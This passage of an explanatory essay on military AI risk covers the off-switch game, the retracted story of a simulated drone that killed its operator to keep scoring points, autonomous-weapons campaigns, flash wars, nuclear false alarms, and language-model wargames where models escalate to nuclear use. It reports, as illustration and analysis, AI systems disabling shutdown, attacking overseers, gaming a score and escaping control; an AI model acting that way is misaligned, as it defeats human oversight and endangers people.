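Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want can't tell which actions to propose. Extra uncertainty also reduces the robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose among. The game is played only once, and the person is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn about the action another way might disable the switch first, find out more, and then decide for itself.

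The most important assumption is that the robot is trying to do what is best for the person. The chess robot is not, so a person's objection gives it no information about how to win at chess. The game therefore shows one way to build a machine that has reason to accept correction, but a machine with a fixed and mistaken goal would have no such reason.

### The drone that was said to kill its operator

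In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, appeared to describe a simulated test in which an armed drone turned on its human operator. Robinson and Bridgewater's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* reported his account, which he gave at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. In that account, the drone earned points for finding and destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but the operator made the final decision on each strike. When the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator because the refusal kept it from earning points. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone instead destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it.

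In their heading for the story, Robinson and Bridgewater asked whether Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, was already here. On the evening of Thursday, 1 June, the story reached a much larger audience through Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*. According to Channel 4, that article drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours, and Insider and Fox News ran similar headlines. One tweet, shared hundreds of times, mentioned the simulation only in an attached screenshot.

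The next day the Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) could not establish where the thought experiment had come from.

According to Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023), an Air Force spokesperson said that Hamilton's comments had probably been "taken out of context". That explanation is hard to reconcile with the society's original report, which quoted him as saying "We were training it in simulation". Reporters repeated the claim too readily but did not invent it. Hamilton maintained that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to realise that the outcome was plausible.

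The story never happened, so it isn't evidence of how AI drones behave, but it does illustrate what a badly chosen score can reward. Suppose a drone finds ten missile sites, and its operator would approve six strikes and forbid four. The table gives the drone's total score under three scoring rules if it obeys, or if it first attacks the operator or the tower and then destroys every site.

| Scoring rule | Obeys | Kills the operator first | Destroys the tower first |
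|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points for each site destroyed | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, minus 200 for killing the operator | 60 | −100 | 100 |
| 10 points for each approved strike, none for others | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first rule, the drone loses 40 points by obeying the operator and none by killing them. The second rule forbids only the bad action that the trainers have thought of, so the drone can still gain points from another. The third removes the reason to silence the operator but is still unsafe, because the drone could now gain points by getting more strikes approved, for instance by showing the operator misleading pictures.

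The story also depends on the drone being able to fire without approval. If the weapon stayed locked until the operator approved a strike, killing the operator would earn no points under any of these rules. And a drone in training could learn this tactic only if the simulation included an operator and a tower that it could attack. These gaps were reason to doubt the story even before the correction, and BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* reported that the defence and AI experts it consulted were very sceptical.

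Omohundro's talk contained a simpler example of the same mistake. If a chess robot is scored by the number in its win counter, the easiest way for it to improve its score is to raise that number without playing chess. Facebook's bargaining chatbots, with their garbled English, were a real case. Hamilton's imaginary drone treated the operator's refusal as an obstacle to earning points. A drone built like the robot in the off-switch game would instead treat the refusal as evidence that the target was a poor choice.

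### What weapons would add

An armed drone that pursues the wrong goal can kill people before anyone notices the mistake, whereas a similar error in a chess program only spoils some games. Weapons therefore make an alignment failure more dangerous, even if the machine is not very intelligent. People who fear runaway AI disagree about whether it would need weapons to overpower humanity.

Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone* explains that Skynet, in the *Terminator* films, tries to wipe out humanity because people are a threat to it. Its motive is much like the chess robot's. But the American military has put Skynet in charge of nuclear weapons, so it does not have to build an arsenal or break into one. That part of the plot requires a reckless decision by people but no special assumptions about machines. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, told the BBC in the week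 of the drone story that the military was "one of the worst places" to put a superintelligent AI.

Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that a powerful AI would have reason to arm itself whatever its final goal. If its goals covered the whole Earth, its opponents would include owners who might switch it off, governments, and other teams with their own AI systems, and it would need some means of defeating them. They think this applies even to a benevolent system, which would have to protect people from dangerous rivals.

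Turchin and Denkenberger think a military project is more likely than a civilian one to produce an AI that turns against people. An AI that rebelled against its makers early on would have to escape and improve itself at the same time. Escaping is easier for a small program that focuses on the outside world, while self-improvement is easier for a large one that spends its time on its own workings. An AI whose owners helped it to grow would avoid this conflict, and the owners most willing to help it gain power over the world would be those who wanted that power for themselves. It could still turn on them later. Turchin and Denkenberger regret that AI safety researchers consider it vulgar to mention Skynet, which they believe has led the field to underestimate the powerful but not self-improving systems that existing armed forces might create.

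This argument is a chain of conjectures, one of which looked weak even when they wrote. They acknowledged that private companies, not armies, were the most innovative developers of AI. But they argued that governments might seize civilian research once its military value became clear, as happened at the start of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

Others reply that an AI far more intelligent than people would have no use for ordinary weapons. Turchin and Denkenberger trace this view to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. On this view, the first superintelligent system would quickly improve far beyond every rival. It could then win by means that hardly looked like an attack, such as subtle manipulation over the internet or microscopic machines. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy adds that building an army would make an AI too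 visible, although he thinks it might seize existing nuclear weapons or make small biological ones.

Much of this disagreement is about how large a lead the first such system would have. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine 1,000 teams whose successes are spread randomly over a year, and estimate a typical gap of about eight hours between the first success and the second, though they admit that most real AI teams are not trying to build such a system. A system with only a small lead would have little time to invent new technology, so they expect it to use cruder methods, such as provoking a nuclear war. Keeping AI away from nuclear command could therefore make a great difference if the lead were small, but very little if it were overwhelming.

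Lethal autonomous weapons, which campaigners most want to ban, are not central to either scenario. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that these weapons may even be the safest part of military AI. They worry more about higher-level military systems, which might plan strategy, warn of nuclear attack, design new weapons or fight in computer networks.

An AI system may need less intelligence to do great damage through computer networks than by other means. MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military* describes a 2025 argument by Dubber and Lazar about military agents that plan and carry out whole cyber operations by themselves. Such an agent could do great damage without being superintelligent or capturing a missile. It could copy itself, spread its work over many computers and keep duplicates of its data, so its operators might not be able to stop it by shutting down any one computer.

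## The view that people armed with obedient machines are the danger

Many of the researchers who campaigned against autonomous weapons in the late 2010s worried about machines that do exactly what people tell them. If a dictator orders drones to kill everyone on a list and they do, nothing has malfunctioned. Apart from the few states with nuclear weapons, anyone who wanted to kill thousands of people used to need many helpers, some of whom might refuse, desert or warn the victims. The campaigners feared that autonomous weapons would make most of those helpers unnecessary.

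### Two letters and a pledge

In July 2015 Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, announced the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* at a conference in Buenos Aires. Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, helped to organise the letter. The letter said that armies could field autonomous weapons within years, not decades, and predicted that these would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", after the cheap rifle that armies and guerrillas use all over the world. It argued that the weapons would need no rare or expensive raw materials, so every major military power could mass-produce them, and terrorists, dictators and warlords would eventually get them too.

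The signers wanted a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They did not object to cruise missiles or to drones whose pilots choose every target, and they accepted that AI could make battlefields safer, especially for civilians. They wanted the ban partly because they feared that weapons work would turn the public against their field.

Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed the letter at its launch. By mid-January 2016, according to Stop Killer Robots, 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 others had signed, so only about 15 percent of the signatures came from researchers. The total later passed 34,000.

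Company founders wrote the second letter, in August 2017. Fortune (2017) reported 116 signers, and *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (Conn, 2017) reported nearly 100 companies in 26 countries. The signers included Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, and the deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) warned of wars larger than any before and too fast for humans to comprehend. The signers also complained that the first formal meeting of government experts, due to open that day, had been cancelled because a few states had not paid their contributions. The press release called for a ban, but the letter asked governments only to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", so a founder who wanted strict rules but no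 ban could have signed it.

Both letters asked governments to act, but in July 2018 researchers and companies made a promise about their own conduct. Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, reported that 2,400 individuals and more than 160 companies and organisations, including Google DeepMind, had promised not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, or to support anyone else in doing so. The pledge covered weapons that identify, target and kill a person with no human in the loop, but not systems that only shoot down other weapons, as the Phalanx does with missiles.

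Some signers also worried about machines that disobey. Russell and Anca Dragan, who signed the pledge, had worked on the off-switch game. Steve Omohundro, who came up with the thought experiment about a chess robot that kills, had signed the founders' letter.

### Killing without an army

Russell's main argument is that autonomous weapons let an army use more weapons at once without more people to control them. A remotely piloted drone needs a pilot while it hunts, so using twice as many at once takes twice as many pilots. An autonomous weapon needs nobody's attention after launch, so the number in use depends on how many its owner can buy, move and launch. Once people hand killing over to software, Russell told Crowder (2017) in an interview, "you can have as much death as you want". He compared this with Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its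 software repeats the same steps for each one.

The table shows how the number of staff might grow. It assumes that five people plan an attack, one person can prepare and launch 50 weapons, and each piloted weapon needs its own pilot. The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

| Weapons used at once | Staff if people pilot them | Staff if they are autonomous |
|---|---|---|
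| 50 | 56 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 1,025 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 10,205 | 205 |

Attackers with 1,000 drones would need only 100 pilots if each flew ten drones in turn. But the attack would take about ten times as long, giving people time to hide or fight back. Using more autonomous weapons also takes more staff to transport and launch them. Even so, 25 people can keep a secret more easily than 1,025, and there are far fewer who might refuse.

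Russell thought that weapons with 90 percent reliability, or even 50 percent, would be enough for a massacre, because someone planning one can tolerate failures that a maker of self-driving cars cannot. This is one reason the argument does not depend on highly intelligent machines.

The danger depends on large numbers of weapons. Russell conceded that anyone with only a few dozen drones may as well pilot them, so autonomy adds little to a small attack. He therefore thought a treaty could help even if terrorists ignored it. Recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, but the treaty against these weapons has kept companies from mass-producing them, and chemical suppliers check who is placing large orders.

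Autonomous weapons could also be selective, unlike a nuclear bomb, which kills everyone nearby. Tegmark, quoted in War on the Rocks, imagined a million drones leaving one truck to kill only "a prescribed category of people". The drones might identify their victims by face, uniform or apparent ethnic group. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks this selectivity would make governments more willing to use autonomous weapons than other weapons of mass destruction. An invader could take a city without destroying its buildings, and attackers might have fewer qualms about a weapon that spares everyone they don't consider an enemy.

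Aguirre also made a rough estimate of the cost. If each drone cost $100 and half of them succeeded, each death would cost $200, which he doubled to allow for delivery. At $400 each, 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. That is in the same range as a single nuclear warhead, which also takes billions to develop. A critic pointed out that the cheapest small drones could fly only about 100 metres and that longer-range models cost several hundred or several thousand dollars. At $1,000 a drone, the same calculation gives $4,000 per death.

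The attackers might also stay hidden. Russell, Tegmark and Walsh warned of cheap miniature robots that could kill thousands of people anonymously. Unlike an army on the move, which is hard to disguise, a swarm with no pilots might leave little evidence of who sent it, and a state cannot deter attackers it has no hope of identifying.

### The film and its critics

Russell thought the campaigners were failing to explain this to officials and the public, so he proposed a film. The Future of Life Institute funded *Slaughterbots*, which lasts about eight minutes, and released it in November 2017. In it, a company executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and kills a dummy, then boasts that a $25 million order could kill half a city. Unknown people later use the drones to murder politicians and student activists. The drones were computer-generated, but Russell told Crowder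 that building real ones would take good engineering and no research breakthrough, and guessed that a wartime crash programme could do it in under two years.

Diplomats could watch the film at that month's CCW meeting in Geneva, and it had over two million views by late December. Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, then attacked the film in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He considered it excellent propaganda but a very poor argument for a ban.

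Scharre agreed that the technology existed. His objection was to four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), an article hostile to the film, reproduces:

- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

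He thought these ranged from questionable to fanciful. The American government was already working on ways to jam, shoot down and trap small drones, and even chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. He also doubted that a ban would help. The technology was already so common that nothing could keep terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. A ban might not even cover the drones in the film, since they distinguish carefully between targets.

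Scharre trusted governments to keep military drones from terrorists, though he admitted that nobody could stop home-made ones. These positions are compatible because a group that builds its own drones will probably have only a few, and Russell agreed that autonomy adds little to an attack of that size. The two disagreed about whether governments would build the weapons by the thousand and then lose control of them.

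Russell, Aguirre, Tegmark and Ariel Conn replied in January 2018. According to the extracts in *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), they called autonomous weapons potential weapons of mass destruction because a few people could launch "essentially unlimited numbers" of them. They considered this an inescapable consequence of autonomy. They pointed out that one small drone designed to kill people, the Switchblade, was already in mass production. They also thought history contradicted Scharre's pessimism about bans.

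The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Autonomy removes only one limit on the number of weapons, the need for pilots. The argument does not show that any government would want such a stockpile, or that defences would fail. The Switchblade was good evidence against the claim that nobody would mass-produce small killing drones, but weaker evidence about autonomy, because a person chose its targets.

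Russell had also told Crowder that he knew of no effective defence against a large swarm. A navy laser could bring down one fairly large drone at a time, and defensive swarms would have to be stationed almost everywhere someone might attack. He acknowledged that he knew nothing about classified defences.

### What drone warfare has shown since

The war in Ukraine has largely shown that Russell was right about supply. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes how cheap consumer drones, racing drones and long-range attack drones became potent weapons there, and warns that extremist groups could adopt them. *What happens when war gets automated?*, published by the charity Founders Pledge, puts the cost of killing a Russian soldier with a drone at around $1,000. That is two and a half times Aguirre's estimate, but close enough to show that his figure was not absurd.

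Each side was partly right about defences. Armies use jamming, physical barriers and interception, much as Scharre expected, but these have not stopped drones from killing large numbers of soldiers. Another article from the Combating Terrorism Center finds that defences against drones and laws on drone use are struggling to keep up. Jamming also gives armies a reason to make their drones autonomous, because losing the link to the pilot matters much less if the drone can finish the attack by itself.

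Scharre's doubts about terrorists have held up better so far. Rebels in Syria attacked Russian bases with drones that followed preset satellite coordinates, so non-state groups can use simple automated aircraft. But those drones did not search for particular people, and nobody has carried out anything like the mass killings in the film. Founders Pledge reports that a question on a public forecasting site about whether an autonomous assassination would happen by 2025 resolved "no". Forecasters on the same site still put the chance that "slaughterbots" would kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035 at 75 percent.

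The scaling argument remains mostly untested because people still control most military drones. Ukraine shows that cheap drones can kill on a large scale when an army has many trained operators. This fits Russell's account of piloted weapons but is little evidence of what a small group could do without those operators. The reliance on operators may be changing. Founders Pledge calls slaughterbots a regular feature of the Ukrainian battlefield and mentions early reports of a drone that locks onto soldiers' faces and fires. If the reports are right, part of the film's technology is now used in combat, though without the swarm that made the film frightening.

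### What became of the pledge

DeepMind already opposed military work before the pledge. Hassabis has said that when Google bought the company in 2014, the agreement ruled out military and intelligence uses of its technology. But in February 2025 he co-wrote the announcement that Google was dropping its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance. In April 2026 Google let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", hours after more than 600 employees asked it to refuse.

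Whether this broke the pledge depends partly on the contract. According to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026), the contract bars the use of AI for autonomous weapons without human oversight but denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026), Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who left the company in June, sees no binding restriction in the contract. He argues that colleagues who had signed the pledge should have explained why staying was consistent with it, said that they no longer held to it, or resigned. Turner is describing an argument he lost, and the full contract is secret. But a restriction that Google cannot enforce leaves the Pentagon to decide what counts as human oversight, so the deal is at least hard to reconcile with a promise not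 to "support" such weapons.

Musk's position has changed too. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported in February that two of his companies, SpaceX and xAI, had entered a secretive Pentagon contest to develop autonomous drone swarms that obey spoken commands. Tangermann's *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms* compared this with the letter and the pledge that Musk had signed. A swarm that flies itself would violate the pledge's wording only if it could kill without a person approving each killing.

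Some researchers still resign over the issue. Sofia Liguori, an engineer at Google DeepMind, left in October 2026 over the company's military contracts with the United States and Israel. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts her with the researchers who had quit for fear that AI might turn against humanity. Liguori did not want to help build technology that makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war. The 2015 signers' worry about their profession also persists. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) predicts that the growing fusion of civilian and military work will greatly damage both AI research and trust in the field.

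### One cause or two

Russell met a very senior Defense Department official who told him, in all seriousness, that experts saw no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet. The campaigners had never claimed there was such a risk. Russell told Crowder that this misunderstanding was one of his reasons for making the film.

Walsh and Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who also campaigned for a ban, resisted the *Terminator* comparison as well. The comparison makes the danger seem to depend on machines clever enough to rebel, so officials can put off acting until such machines exist. It also suggests that the remedy is obedience, which would have prevented Skynet's war on humanity but would make a dictator's drones more useful to the dictator. When Walsh promoted the 2018 pledge, he argued that machines lack the ethics to decide who lives and dies, an objection that applies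 to simple machines at least as much as to intelligent ones.

Some people who feared runaway AI complained, conversely, that *Slaughterbots* distracted the public from AI systems that might improve themselves without limit. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* examines arguments from both sides and identifies conditions under which drone swarms could become a global catastrophic risk. Drones would have to cost less than a dollar each, defences lag behind, and armies want swarms as strategic weapons that could kill civilians. General AI would also have to arrive late relative to progress in simpler AI and manufacturing. The article concludes that drone swarms alone are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence but could contribute to such a threat.

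The Future of Life Institute worked on both problems and saw no need to choose between them. *FLI January, 2018 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2018) featured an article that called people concerned with the safety of present and future AI "natural allies". Aguirre argues that restricting autonomous weapons would also reduce the danger from runaway AI. Governments that want to control very powerful AI will have to restrain a race between rivals, deal with military secrecy and agree on which decisions machines may take. Autonomous weapons raise the same difficulties while the machines are still fairly simple, so an agreement on them would provide practice and a precedent. Existing bodies that set rules for civilian AI would provide less of either, because they usually leave out military questions.

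Aguirre also sees a technical connection, because designers of autonomous weapons and of more general AI face much the same choice about whether a machine should be able to refuse orders. A weapon that can refuse an illegal order might also disobey at the wrong time, but one that can never refuse removes one of the traditional obstacles to atrocities.

One critic replied that a ban would give up a chance to learn how to build safe military systems. The critic also asked whether the treaty against landmines, which are simple autonomous weapons, had taught anyone much about governing advanced AI. Aguirre answered that the ban on biological weapons is the better comparison, and that engineers could still practise on defensive and non-lethal systems, which hardly anyone wants to prohibit.

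The argument that a ban would set a precedent is stronger than the argument that it would protect people directly. A ban on drones that hunt people would not cover cyber weapons or military planning software, which worried Turchin and Denkenberger more. But a ban can set a precedent only if states agree to one. In 2017 Russell thought a ban within ten years was less likely than not. About a year of that period is left, and states have not even agreed to negotiate.

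## The view that automated forces could start a war nobody chose

A war could also start without any person or machine intending it. Two rival armies might each give their weapons sensible defensive orders, and the weapons might then react to each other so quickly that fighting started or escalated before people could intervene. Paul Scharre, the critic of *Slaughterbots*, calls this a flash war. It differs from Musk's fear of an AI that deliberately starts a world war.

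### Two swarms and no circuit breaker

The term comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. Trading programs responded to falling prices by selling, which pushed prices down further and set off more selling. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in an important market for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

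Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, give a simpler example. In April 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million because two sellers' pricing programs were reacting to each other. One program set its price just below the other seller's, and the other set its price about 27 percent above the first's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27 percent, so ten rounds raised them almost elevenfold. Both programs followed their owners' rules, but neither owner wanted the result. Nobody bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually intervened.

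Altmann and Sauer expect similar feedback between swarms of armed drones. Suppose two countries in a crisis have swarms patrolling close to each other. Each army fears losing its drones if the other fires first, so it programs them to shoot back at the first sign of attack. Sunlight glints off one drone, and the other side's swarm classifies the flash as a rocket launch and fires. The swarm under attack fires back, and both governments learn of the battle after it has begun.

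An army can test its own swarm, but it cannot test it against a rival's secret software. There is also no authority over both armies comparable to a stock exchange's regulator. Scharre made this point in Foreign Policy (2018), noting that battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that suspend trading when prices move too fast.

Armies could avoid the problem by requiring a person's approval before their drones act, but the delay may cause a swarm to lose to one that acts without approval. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only in contests too fast for human reactions, such as cyber warfare. He conceded that the country might have to reconsider if a rival were more willing to delegate.

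A clash between drones could also affect nuclear forces. Altmann and Sauer point out that swarms might attack the antennas and sensors that a nuclear force relies on, or help hunt submarines carrying nuclear missiles. The possibility of such an attack would make a nuclear-armed rival more nervous, even if the attack would probably fail. Altmann and Sauer accept that this feedback would not occur against an enemy without autonomous weapons.

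Programs can produce a result nobody chose, as the comparison with markets shows, but it does not follow that a skirmish would grow into a war. Selling can continue for as long as traders have shares, whereas a swarm soon runs out of drones and ammunition. A government would then have to send more forces, unless it had automated that decision too. The greater danger may be that each government mistakes the other's malfunction for a deliberate attack. No flash war has happened yet, and Scharre put the idea as a question when he discussed it with 80,000 Hours.

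### The Patriot shootings

A single automated system can also make a fatal mistake while people supervise it. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American crew using a Patriot air defense system shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both men on board. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar, so the crew thought they were under attack.

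British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The computer used very broad criteria to recognise such missiles, and the equipment that should have identified the jet as friendly had probably failed. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed.

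Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the computer displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Scharre, the commander had ordered the launchers made ready but had not ordered anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that friendly aircraft had outnumbered enemy targets in the war by about 4,000 to one. At that ratio, even a rare error is likely to hit a friendly aircraft. The Patriot crews were supervising the automated system and could have stopped the first shot, but the display that misled them was also their main evidence about what was in the sky.

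The victims were allies, so the shootings did not widen the war. If a Patriot had shot down a Russian jet during a crisis, Russia's government would have had to guess whether someone had meant to do it.

### What a single alarm is worth

Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) opens with a nuclear false alarm. On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when its computers signalled the launch of an American missile, and then of four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles. The satellite system was new, and ground radar had detected nothing. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

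Petrov later said he had thought the odds were about even. He had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might have dismissed the alarm without him, so nobody can know whether he prevented a war. But he used his knowledge of how a nuclear attack would probably begin, which the warning system lacked.

Some arithmetic shows why doubt was reasonable. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, or about one attack every 274 years. A sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 percent of peaceful days, or about once every three years. These figures are invented, but they describe a good sensor watching for a very rare event. The table shows the expected results over ten million days.

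| | Days | One sensor gives an alarm | Two independent sensors both give an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 100 | 99 | 98 |
| No attack | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 | about 10 |
| Share of alarms that are real | | about 1% | about 91% |

With one sensor, the chance that an alarm is real is 99 ÷ (99 + 10,000), or about 1 percent. The sensor is rarely wrong on any given day, but peaceful days are so much more common than attacks that most of its alarms are false. A country that retaliated automatically after every alarm would hit an innocent rival about 99 times out of 100, and would have a 97 percent chance of doing so at least once within ten years.

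A second sensor of the same quality greatly changes the result if its errors are unrelated to the first sensor's. When both give an alarm, the chance of a real attack is about 91 percent. When only the first does, the chance is about 1 in 10,000. But if the country required both alarms, it would miss about two attacks in 100 instead of one. Even then, about one double alarm in eleven would be false, which is far too many for an automatic nuclear response.

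Real sensors are seldom fully independent. One of the Cold War false alarms that Altmann and Sauer mention came from a training tape that someone had loaded into an early-warning system by mistake. An error like that can mislead everyone who relies on the system, however many sensors feed it. If a tenth of each sensor's false alarms came from a shared cause, the chance that an alarm from both sensors was real would fall from 91 percent to about 9 percent.

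The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. If a crisis raised the daily chance of attack to 1 in 1,000, an alarm from one sensor would be real about half the time, which happens to match Petrov's estimate. People therefore have more reason to believe an alarm during a crisis, but acting on a false one could start the war they fear.

A computer could do this arithmetic better than a frightened officer, and its designers could make it wait for several sensors to agree. But the designers would have to know how often the sensors fail together and how likely an attack is, and nobody has the data to estimate either reliably. A person who doubts the whole system offers some protection against causes of error that the designers never considered.

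### Perimeter and the American "dead hand"

Soviet leaders worried that an American strike might kill them before they could order retaliation, so they built Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, which entered service in the mid-1980s. By most accounts, leaders would switch it on during a crisis. Its sensors would monitor for the light, radiation and shock waves of nuclear explosions, while the system checked whether it could still reach the high command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the high command, authority to launch would pass to officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles.

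This makes Perimeter less automatic than its nickname suggests. Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*, which summarises an analysis by Schwartz and Horowitz, likewise says the system could delegate launch authority to a lower-ranking operator. The Soviet leadership reportedly considered and rejected a version with no people in it. Outsiders cannot check how the system works now.

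Perimeter may even have made a mistaken launch less likely. Leaders confident that their forces will retaliate after their deaths have less reason to launch on a warning that may be false. Nuclear explosions on a country's own territory are also much harder to misread than a flash on a satellite image.

In August 2019, Lowther and McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed something similar for the United States in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. They argued that the country had built its nuclear command system for an era when missiles would come from deep inside Soviet territory and leave time to react. As *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) summarises their case, hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and AI-enabled weapons had cut that time so much that the country needed a new system. They suggested using AI to detect an attack and direct a response that leaders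 had chosen in advance. Five years later, they renewed the proposal in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, citing China's growing arsenal and Russia's nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine.

The proposal drew quick opposition. O'Brien (2019) argued in *Whither Skynet?* that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, strongly favoured military AI but made an exception for nuclear command and control.

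Lowther and McGiffin are right that a president might have only minutes to decide. But automation that acts on warnings is a poor solution, because leaving less time to check an alarm raises the risk of responding to a false one. The United States can also retaliate without deciding quickly, because it keeps missile submarines hidden at sea. The summary of ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former American officials, concludes that the United States does not need an automated nuclear chain of command but that Russia does.

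In a 2018 RAND Corporation study of AI and the risk of nuclear war, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn drew on workshops with experts and concluded that AI could weaken nuclear stability by 2040 even without controlling any weapons. If AI became very good at finding mobile missile launchers and submarines, a country might fear losing its arsenal to a first strike and be tempted to fire early. It might do so even if its rival's AI was worse than it believed. Geist and Lohn also found that, in fortunate circumstances, better intelligence could make nuclear rivals more secure.

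A government might also automate its arsenal to make its threats more convincing, because a machine with fixed orders will not back down from a nuclear strike as a leader might. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that this could make nuclear threats more effective. They gave more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public a scenario in which Russia attacks Estonia and threatens NATO with nuclear weapons if it intervenes. In one version people controlled the Russian response, and in the other an automated system would react if it detected intervention. According to Fakti.bg, members of the public who read the automated version were over 13 percent more likely to believe Russia would carry out the threat, and MPs who read it were about 9 percent more likely to favour giving up Estonia's defence.

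Most participants' positions did not change, and a survey cannot reproduce the pressure of a real crisis. But even a moderate effect gives leaders a reason to automate or to pretend that they have. A bluff would be hard to expose, and a real automated system could launch a nuclear strike in response to a false detection.

### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have put large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries. Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran the first of these experiments to draw wide attention. As *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts, they told five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to act as national decision-makers who could negotiate trade deals, launch cyber attacks or use nuclear weapons. Another model worked out the consequences. All five models, which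 are now long out of date, showed some escalation early on, sometimes suddenly, though peaceful actions were more common and nuclear strikes were rare.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in which two models played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each turn, both models simultaneously chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and announced an intention, which could be a lie. Occasionally an "accident" replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only that model knew it was an accident. The table shows how often each model reached at least a given level of escalation.

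| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical weapons are smaller and meant for the battlefield, while strategic strikes hit an enemy's homeland. The percentages in the last column represent very few cases. Each model played six games against each rival and both sides of one game against itself, so 7 percent is one case in 14 and 14 percent is two. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from the accident rule, although the model had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini started an all-out war deliberately. Payne also reports that both sides used nuclear signalling in 95 percent of games, but this includes alerts and posturing, so it is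 not a rate of nuclear use.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game that had a deadline and in 17 percent of its games without one. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing badly, and at most the models reduced the violence.

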